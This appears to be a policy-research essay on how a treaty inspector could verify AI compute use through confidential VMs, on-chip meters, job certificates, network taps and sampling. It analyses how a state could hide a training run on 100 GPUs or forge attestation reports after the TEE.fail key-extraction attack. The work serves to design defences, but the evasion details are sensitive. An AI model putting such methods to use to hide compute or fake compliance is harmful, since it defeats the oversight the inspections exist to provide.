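Suppose the approved software passes every review. The operator runs it in CVMs on most of its GPUs and answers all the inspector's requests truthfully. The operator then uses its hypervisor to start another CVM that runs a training program. The approved CVMs can't detect this, because the hardware isolates CVMs from one another. The inspector doesn't know the extra CVM exists, so never asks it for a report.

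Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan" and gives an example. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the data centre performs 10¹⁹. Hiding 1% of that gives the operator 10¹⁷ operations per second. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level in the revoked American order. The hidden work would reach it in

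10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Her post rounds this to about 100 days. The estimate assumes the hidden chips run at full speed, which they never do in real training. At 40% utilisation, the same job would take about 289 days.

| Hidden share of the data centre | Equivalent number of GPUs | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations at full utilisation | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
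| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 |
| 5% | 500 | 23 | 58 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 | 29 |

To rule out a hidden run of this size within a year, the inspector would have to account for all but 0.32% of the data centre's capacity, or all but 0.79% if the hidden chips run at only 40% utilisation. A power meter isn't nearly precise enough. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's study of hidden computing, even the method that combined a meter with re-running the declared work left 5.9% unexplained. That share of this data centre could reach the threshold in under three weeks at full utilisation. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the inspector would have to be ten times as precise, because the same 100 GPUs would be only 0.1% of the total.

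The operator could hide the work by setting aside 100 GPUs or by borrowing every GPU for about 14 minutes a day. Setting GPUs aside is simpler, because confidential mode wipes a GPU whenever it changes hands, so a training program on borrowed GPUs would have to reload everything each day.

An inspector with a list of all 10,000 GPUs could require an approved CVM to attest to each one. The GPU's own report wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't identify the job. These checks would expose the 100 missing GPUs, but detecting GPUs briefly diverted to hidden work would also require surprise requests. Baker and colleagues suggest sending these at random times with a short deadline. If a GPU spends 1% of its time on hidden work and can't switch back before the deadline, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

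All this covers only the chips on the list, and the operator's government might have another, undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, though chips already sold would be harder to trace. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and the hidden job in this example needs only 100 GPUs.

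### A monitor inside the protected space

Gloria Z's own design puts the monitoring software inside the CVM:

1. The operator starts a CVM with the approved inference program and a monitor.
2. The inspector checks the reports from the CVM and its GPUs.
3. The monitor sends every request through the safety filters and records the computing it used.
4. At regular intervals, the monitor adds a summary to a log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

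If the filters flag a conversation, they pass it to another protected system, which determines what action to take. Neither the company nor the inspector has to read ordinary users' messages. The monitor can also check a user's permission or age without revealing the user's identity to anyone.

Confidential computing keeps the conversations private and stops the operator from removing the monitor. But the monitor can record only what happens in its own confidential virtual machine, so the inspector needs the list of chips and the surprise requests to detect the 100 hidden GPUs.

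Researchers disagree about how soon this could be ready. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to regulate AI inference, concludes that companies could adapt existing products to comply, within two to three years, with a requirement to run inference inside TEEs. Google, for example, already sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer customers its Gemini models running inside them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that attestation good enough for governance still needs research and development. One reason Ansari gives, that confidential mode doesn't support several GPUs together, is out of date now that Blackwell servers support eight. A bigger reason for the disagreement is probably that a state trying to deceive an inspector is much harder to guard against than a company trying to satisfy a regulator.

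Many older GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a workaround for differentially private training, which protects the privacy of people in the data. A TEE on the CPU stores the model and makes every update to its weights. It sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected GPU and repeats random parts to check the results. This could show that the declared training was done accurately, but not that the GPU was used for nothing else.

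### A meter on the chip

The chip could instead count all its own work, whichever CVM requested it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how compute accounting on the chip itself might work:

1. The chip creates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the inspector before any counting starts.
2. A meter on the chip records clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally inside a TEE.
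3. The chip signs the reading with its private key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the reading with the operator's declarations.

The second CVM is now visible, because its operations add to the same count. Suppose the 10,000 GPUs run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, so that their meters should show about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If the declared work accounts for only 3.0 × 10²⁵, then 10²⁴ operations, or about 3% of the total, are unaccounted for. Detecting a gap that small would require the operator's estimates of its declared work to be off by less than 3%. The meters would also have to count operations, not just clock cycles, which show how long a chip has been running but not how much arithmetic it did.

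The inspector also needs to know which chips worked together, or the operator could report part of a training run as a small job. O'Gara and colleagues suggest either fixing the chips into groups that can't exchange much data with outsiders or giving each chip an adjustable limit on its number of partners. The link encryption in confidential mode could help enforce such limits, because a chip would share its keys only with permitted partners.

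An operator could get around the limits by compromising only a few chips. Two groups of chips can train copies of the same model on different data and exchange only their averaged weight changes, which the compromised chips could carry between the groups. Better methods for training across distant data centres would make this even easier.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. One scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add less than 1% to an H100's transistor count. Another puts a separate guard processor next to the chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The cheapest uses the performance counters that the H100 already has, but NVIDIA designed these for debugging, and an attacker could access them through the firmware.

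Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in late 2026, the chips would therefore be widespread by about 2032 to 2034.

### A certificate for every job

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer, once fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

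Their on-chip layer goes further than a meter:

1. A feature called *secure boot* lets each chip run only approved system software.
2. The operator labels each job as training or inference and states where its weights and data are in memory.
3. The system software examines the code and the movement of data to check that the label is right.
4. It tests whether the model has the properties that the treaty requires.
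5. The chip signs a certificate describing the job.

An operator could run a forbidden job and throw away the certificate. The simplest defence is a counter on the chip that can only go up. If the counter shows 412 certificates and the operator hands over 411, the inspector knows one is missing. The certificates could also record how much computing each job used, so the inspector could compare the total with what the chips could have done. A stricter option is to make the chips slow down unless they receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

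The operator might also secretly add a few chips without the approved software to the cluster and route forbidden work through them. To prevent this, the compliant chips could exchange data only with chips that prove they run the same software.

This design requires secure boot. The certificates could work without confidential computing, but adding it would let the inspector test a secret model with secret questions. The labels are the weak point, because nobody yet knows how to recognise weights and training data reliably when the operator is trying to disguise them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around both the on-chip layer and the external devices until much more research has been done. They consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready.

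### Sealed records of network traffic

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online for criticism, avoids relying on the AI chips at all. It treats attestation as a single chain of trust that rival states are unlikely to accept, and collects its evidence from the network cables:

1. A device called a *network tap* copies the traffic on each monitored cable and calculates hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes.
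2. The operator stores the original traffic and may add an index, stating for example that certain hashes cover a chatbot's answer.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator enters the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the work and judge whether the treaty allows it.
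6. They release a short verdict and nothing else.

If an operator alters its records after they have been hashed, they will no longer match the hashes. An operator that can't produce the records also fails the check.

The draft calls for at least three separate sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, so the two sides don't have to agree on a computer they both trust. All the sets receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if their answers match. If a machine were rigged to send out the operator's secrets, its answer would differ from the others, which would block the message and start an investigation.

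*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to the taps, with processors from each side checking one another's hashes. The scheme is meant to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but others must decide which declared work is acceptable.

For inference, the draft proposes taps around groups of a few hundred GPUs, because traffic within a group is too fast to record easily. The job on the 100 hidden GPUs could fit inside one group, in which case the traffic between its GPUs would never reach a tap.

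The operator would still need to get the finished model out. Outgoing traffic is supposed to match work that the isolated computers can reproduce, which leaves little room to hide anything in it. The draft also sets a target of keeping secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each would take about 35 years to leak out. A smaller or compressed model would leak faster, but this is a strong defence if the limit holds.

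To leave no room for a half-trained model, the inspector could also fill the GPUs' memory with random numbers and demand some of them back at short notice. This would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks.

In principle, engineers could build the system from parts already on sale and add it to existing data centres, but nobody has yet tested the complete design. Monitoring legitimate training would be harder than monitoring inference, because the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or record much faster links. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds.

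### Re-running a sample

The inspector can't repeat all the operator's work, but a random sample can be surprisingly informative. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Records checked, all found correct | Largest false share that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
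| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These figures come from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. They don't depend on the size of the data centre, so checking 3,000 records is as informative at a huge site as at a small one. However, they apply only to work that left a record, so finding a thousand correct chatbot answers would not reveal a training run that no tap recorded.

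Re-running also has to give the same answer as the original. GPUs round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. To reproduce the original exactly, the isolated computers need data on the type of GPU, the software versions, how the operator split the work between chips and how many requests each batch contained. The draft reports an exact reproduction with a 4-billion-parameter model.

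To check a training run, the inspector would start from one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved version. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could prepare false records that pass this check, for instance by joining pieces of different training runs. Random starting weights and a random order for the data would make false records much harder to produce. But researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a fixed random order won't work when the model generates its own data during training.

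One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition requires every program and chip in the data centre to behave predictably, and that this burden would drive even legitimate work to unmonitored machines. The author replied that such predictability is already normal for inference. The reader agreed but maintained that training is harder.

Two readers also worried about false alarms from the AI programs that would judge whether each job was acceptable. If false alarms are common, a real violation can be mistaken for one. The risk depends a lot on what the treaty requires the programs to check. Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives a yes-or-no answer, while deciding whether a conversation helped somebody commit fraud takes judgement. The draft doesn't settle how the two sides would investigate an alarm.

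*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which use cryptography to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, might eventually replace the isolated computers. The draft cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 were devoted to this, they could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding.

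| Design | Role of confidential computing | Would it find 100 hidden GPUs? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor inside the CVM | Essential | Only with a full list of chips and surprise requests | Most parts are on sale, but not proven against a hostile state |
| Meter on the chip | Can protect the meter and limit which chips work together | Yes, if they are on the list and the count is accurate | Widespread in the early 2030s at best |
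| Certificates for every job | Optional | Yes, if they are on the list and nobody can bypass the system software | Needs research |
| Sealed network records | None, and its encryption can get in the way | Perhaps, when the operator tries to get the results out | A draft design using existing parts |

### Counters and keys

An inspector would want the performance counters that confidential mode turns off. According to Ansari, the H100's counters track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, which is close to the data needed for compute accounting.

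NVIDIA has good reason to turn off the performance counters. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which recovered secrets from such counters because some operations behave differently depending on the values they process. If the operator turned the counters back on for the inspector, that would weaken the protection the tenant paid for.

A compromise looks possible, because attacks of this kind generally need many detailed readings, while an inspector looking for 10²⁴ missing operations could manage with one total per chip per day. NVIDIA could write firmware that signs this daily total and hides anything more detailed. The total would reveal how busy the tenant had been, but the operator can already estimate that from electricity use. Only NVIDIA could make this change, because the GPU accepts only firmware that the company has signed.

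Encryption causes a similar conflict with network taps, which would record only ciphertext from a protected workload. Baker and colleagues see two ways around this. The inspected side could disclose its keys only to chips it supervises, or leave confidential computing off during normal operation. In a rented cluster, the operator doesn't have the keys, so the inspector would also need the tenant's cooperation.

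Gloria Z argues that privacy and inspection are compatible, because an inspector can check how software handles data without seeing the data. This argument works well for accuracy and policy adherence, but less well for completeness, because finding undeclared software requires some measurement of the whole chip or building.

### Who may run a protected workload

Researchers have suggested several conditions for allowing protected workloads, but they haven't written them up as legal rules.

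Gloria Z would allow private AI services if the hardware attests that their software controls access, keeps logs and monitors for misuse. She opposes banning them for being hard to govern, and thinks they could become easier to audit than ordinary services. *Beyond Training* considers a stricter rule under which a regulator would require protected inference.

Baker and colleagues come closest to proposing a restriction on confidential computing. One of their options is to leave it off in normal operation, except for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware. This is meant to make network taps work, not to serve as a general ban, and their whole scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has no rule about confidential mode, but its checks would fail unless somebody could produce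 the original traffic on request. In practice, that would rule out any protected workload whose tenant refused to help.

A treaty could combine these ideas by setting different rules for small and large users. Small users could run protected workloads freely, while large ones would have to include an approved monitor or agree to open a sample of their records. Eight of the GPUs in the example, running at full speed for a year, would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. That is a quarter of the strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a hospital with one server could safely be exempt. The exemption would have to stop at about 31 GPUs under that threshold, but could cover around 3,100 under the 10²⁶ threshold of the revoked American order.

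## When the inspected party owns the hardware

A hospital that rents a protected server knows its cloud provider might snoop, but it doesn't expect the provider to spend a year taking the server apart. A treaty inspector has to allow for the inspected state doing exactly that. The state may own the chips and the building, employ everyone who works there and write the software, which makes it both operator and tenant. It may also have had the servers for years before an inspector first sees them.

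### A different adversary

Gloria Z describes the usual adversary in confidential computing as a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, the adversary is a state that wants to train powerful models in secret, with physical access to the data centre, a large intelligence service and possibly some leverage over the chip vendors.

| | Commercial cloud | Treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|
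| Who might cheat | The operator or its staff | A state that may be operator, tenant and owner |
| What the cheat wants | The tenant's data | Reports that look compliant |
| Physical access | Limited by guards and the risk of exposure | Unlimited, possibly for years |
| Who checks the reports | The tenant, whose own software is on the machine | An outsider who wrote none of the software |
| The chip vendor | Both sides accept it | One side may suspect it of helping the other |

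In commercial use, a false report harms the tenant, so at least one party to the job wants the report to be accurate. At a state's own data centre, the inspector may be the only person who wants an accurate report.

Companies also have little reason to prepare for such an opponent. Gloria Z expects their checks to become less reliable as staff put off updates and ignore key revocations. She would look for that complacency first if she were the adversary.

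### TEE.fail

In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on current Intel and AMD servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

With physical access to an Intel server, researchers extracted the key that certifies its attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine fully up to date. They could then use the key on an unprotected computer to sign a report describing any software they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works at a company that uses TEEs, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. One of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

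The result for AMD is narrower. On AMD's newest server chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an encryption program inside a CVM. They don't claim to have extracted AMD's attestation keys, so they demonstrated forged reports only for Intel.

They also got around NVIDIA's check without extracting a key from a GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

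Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted an older generation of Intel servers.

The low price matters to companies because a dishonest technician could afford the attack. It hardly matters to a state with 10,000 GPUs, which could easily have afforded $170,000. The bigger problem for a treaty is that the attack worked on a fully updated machine and no update can prevent it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, vendors designed their newer TEEs for very low overhead, even though this meant weaker resistance to physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues say that when Intel changed its memory encryption, the amount of memory it could protect rose from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI workloads need that capacity, so Intel can't simply go back to the old design.

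### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, but says Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through a microcode update.

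These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, but they don't help an inspector, because the state under inspection controls the data centre's physical security.

Intel has since published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an operator sign a statement that a particular machine is in its custody. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the tools to use it had not yet shipped and that AMD had announced nothing equivalent. The mechanism helps a customer reject reports from machines outside a data centre that the customer trusts, but it doesn't stop the attack.

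### Tying a GPU to its virtual machine

The borrowed GPU report worked because nothing tied it to the computer that presented it. A nonce doesn't solve this, since a GPU in another building can sign a fresh random number as well as a GPU in the server can.

Several groups are working on this connection. Intel's attestation service can check a CVM and a GPU in one request, but it collects independent evidence for each and sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the report the CPU signs and repeats the CVM's attestation about every 72 minutes. *Binding TDISP Platform Attestation Reports for Confidential VMs* (Trikalinou, 2025) describes TDISP, an industry standard, as a way to verify a device, secure its connection and attach it to a CVM.

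In July 2026, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a draft format for combined CPU and GPU attestation results, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). An optional field records whether the CPU and GPU are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". This gives verifiers a standard way to report the binding but doesn't create it. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink, although they would need to in a large training run.

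These measures should make it harder to borrow a GPU report when the CPU's own report is genuine. They probably wouldn't help once somebody has the CPU's attestation key, because that person could put a borrowed GPU report inside a false CPU report and sign the whole thing. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced a fix of its own.

### What a determined operator could read

TEE.fail weakens both the attestation evidence and the secrecy that vendors advertise. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret key from a blockchain network's protected program without using the machine's attestation key. An operator might try to extract the keys in a CVM's memory that protect traffic to the GPU. The researchers didn't copy a whole AI model, but an attacker might not need to, because a single key can unlock an encrypted copy of the weights on disk.

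An operator could more easily use a forged attestation report to get a key server to send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The model's owner would see an ordinary request in the log.

Traffic between GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper server is unencrypted, which is another weak point. Chutes' *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute*, a blog post by a company in the confidential-computing business, says that only a physical device on the circuit board could intercept this data and that NVIDIA considers such a device out of scope.

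A curious administrator at a large cloud company is still shut out, because these attacks require physical access to the hardware. An intruder would have to get past armed guards and biometric checks, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls the attack "loud" because many people would know about it. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks the real purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

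A government that suspected a foreign tenant of training a forbidden model might still decide that the expense was worth it and order the cloud company to help break into the server. This would partly restore the investigation step that confidential mode takes away from cloud companies. But a regulator shouldn't rely on this, because future chips may fix the vulnerability and nobody has shown that the attack works on a large training run. Foreign tenants, though, should assume that the host state could read their most valuable secrets if it tried hard enough.

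### Forging compliance

In the earlier example, the state wants to train a forbidden model on 100 of the data centre's 10,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the hidden job needs 13 of the 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes each, extracting the keys from those 13 would take a little over three hours.

A small program could then answer the inspector's requests on behalf of the 13 servers. Each answer would include the inspector's fresh random number and the correct measurement for the approved inference software. The state could send the GPUs' reports unaltered, because the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode, and a GPU's report doesn't identify the job.

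A stolen key also defeats surprise requests. These work only if the GPU has to return to the approved software to answer, but the forging program can use the key to answer at once, whatever the GPU is doing.

If the inspector accepts a report from any genuine Intel machine, the state needs only one stolen key to forge reports for the whole site. That key could come from a server in a laboratory unknown to the inspector. The inspector can make this harder by recording which CPU belongs in which server and rejecting reports from any other CPU.

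Searching the servers afterwards would be a poor defence, because the state can remove its equipment once it has the key. Even if it left the equipment in one of the 1,250 servers, an inspector would have to open 1,188 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Power meters and network taps don't rely on the stolen key, so their readings could still contradict the forged reports, though both might miss a job this small.

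### Whoever holds the vendor's keys

A state might not need to break into a chip if it had the vendor's help. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify an attestation key can, in principle, produce valid reports without the chip.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, explains how this could happen at Intel. CENSUS tested protected H100 machines on Google's cloud. It says that Intel keeps one of each processor's root keys in secure hardware and can derive the private key that certifies the machine's reports. Intel could therefore change a report and sign it again, and an inspector couldn't detect this from the signatures because the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely because Intel would have to act maliciously.

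The American government might also put pressure on a vendor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The paper presents the idea that a letter could force a vendor to hand over signing keys as speculation. A demand for records may well not cover keys, but a government has other ways to influence a company during a crisis.

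Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If China joined the treaty, its inspectors couldn't rule out that a vendor had helped an American data centre forge its reports. China might also fear backdoors in the chips at its own sites. And a vendor could make a Chinese data centre that was obeying the treaty fail its inspection by withdrawing the data centre's certificates. Using Chinese chips and keys instead would give the United States the same worries. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors based in one country.

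Each server could have a second security chip, made by a company that the other side trusts, and the inspector could require signatures from both chips so that no vendor could forge a report alone. The second chip would have to measure the software itself, or it would only countersign whatever the first chip reported. Both chips would still be in the inspected state's building, where the state could try to extract their keys.

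*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that if several operators repeat the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But if the work involves secret data, each additional operator is another place from which the data could leak. Extra signatures avoid this problem as long as the second chip never sees the data.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to identify a GPU without a vendor key, by measuring tiny timing differences between chips. This might help an inspector recognise a GPU from an earlier visit, but it wouldn't show what software the GPU was running.

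### Chips that outsiders can check

Several signatures would still leave each side trusting hardware that it can't inspect. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance. CENSUS tried to check some of the software behind the reports and had mixed results:

| Component | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Intel's program for signing reports | CENSUS rebuilt a version from source, and the hash matched |
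| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the CVM | In April 2025, Intel offered no way to reproduce its hash |
| Google's startup firmware for the CVM | Google signs the program but doesn't publish the source code |
| NVIDIA's GPU software | Gu and colleagues found some parts built into the chip and others available only as finished programs |

CENSUS also notes that the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver that loads the GPU's firmware. The tenant has to check the driver through the CPU's report, so a forged CPU report could also hide a malicious driver.

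Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that publish security hardware designs, and says some of this work has reached products such as Chromebooks. These projects focus on small security components, which are much simpler than an AI chip. A state could check such a design for deliberate backdoors, but would also need to know that the factory had followed it. A treaty body could send an auditor to the factory, though every other party would then have to trust the auditor.

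A *physically unclonable function* could remove the vendor's copy of the key by generating the key from tiny, random differences in the silicon, so the factory doesn't have to choose and store one. Probing the chip also tends to destroy those differences. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year programme to build a signing chip this way. A complete open TEE is further off, and its developers still need to study whether it is feasible.

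Publishing a chip's design wouldn't by itself prevent an attack like TEE.fail. The chip could still leak its keys if the design doesn't protect them from someone with physical access.

### Seals, cameras and visits

After TEE.fail, some blockchain networks began checking where machines were and accepting only CPUs on an approved list. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an attestation report from one of Google's Intel-based CVMs doesn't prove that the machine is in a Google building. Google publishes the startup firmware, so the author could run it in his basement and get a report that looks the same.

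A project called Proof of Cloud has people confirm that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. The author says that checking each CPU this way doesn't scale, but a treaty that covered only large AI data centres might manage it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would be faster, except that the operator signs the statement, and under a treaty the operator is the suspect. An international inspectorate would have to sign instead. It could combine these ideas with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors already use:

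1. Inspectors open every server and look for added devices.
2. They watch while staff reset each machine to its factory state. On Intel machines, this creates a new identity, so the inspectorate can reject reports made with keys stolen under the old one.
3. They record and sign the new identities.
4. They seal the servers and install cameras facing the racks.
5. They accept reports only from machines on the list, and return without notice to check the seals.

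Nobody has tested this procedure, and the third step needs tools that Intel hadn't yet released. The workload looks manageable, since a team that needed 15 minutes for each server would finish 1,250 servers in about 39 eight-hour days, and ten teams would finish in about four.

Keeping the servers sealed would be harder. Parts fail regularly in a large data centre, and a technician who replaces one may have all the access the attack requires. An inspector would have to watch each repair or repeat the reset afterwards. A 15-minute camera failure could be long enough to compromise a server, and the state might be able to cause one because it controls the building's electricity. Its engineers could also use spare servers to practise opening and replacing the seals.

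| Safeguard | Against tampering by the inspected state | Against false reports from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Open chip designs | Little help alone | Helps, if the finished chip matches the design and the vendor has no copy of the key |
| Several independent keys | Helps only if at least one chip resists physical attack | Strong, if the vendors don't cooperate |
| A list of approved machines | Stops reports from machines elsewhere | Little help |
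| Seals and cameras | Strong while they work without gaps | None |
| On-site inspection | Helps most before sealing and during repairs | Little help |

Much of the appeal of attestation is that an inspector could do it from another country. But inspectors would have to be at the site for much of the year to check seals and watch repairs. They could use that access to install their own power meters and network taps, which don't rely on an American company's signing key. They would still want the attestation reports, because a power meter can't show which version of a program a server has loaded.
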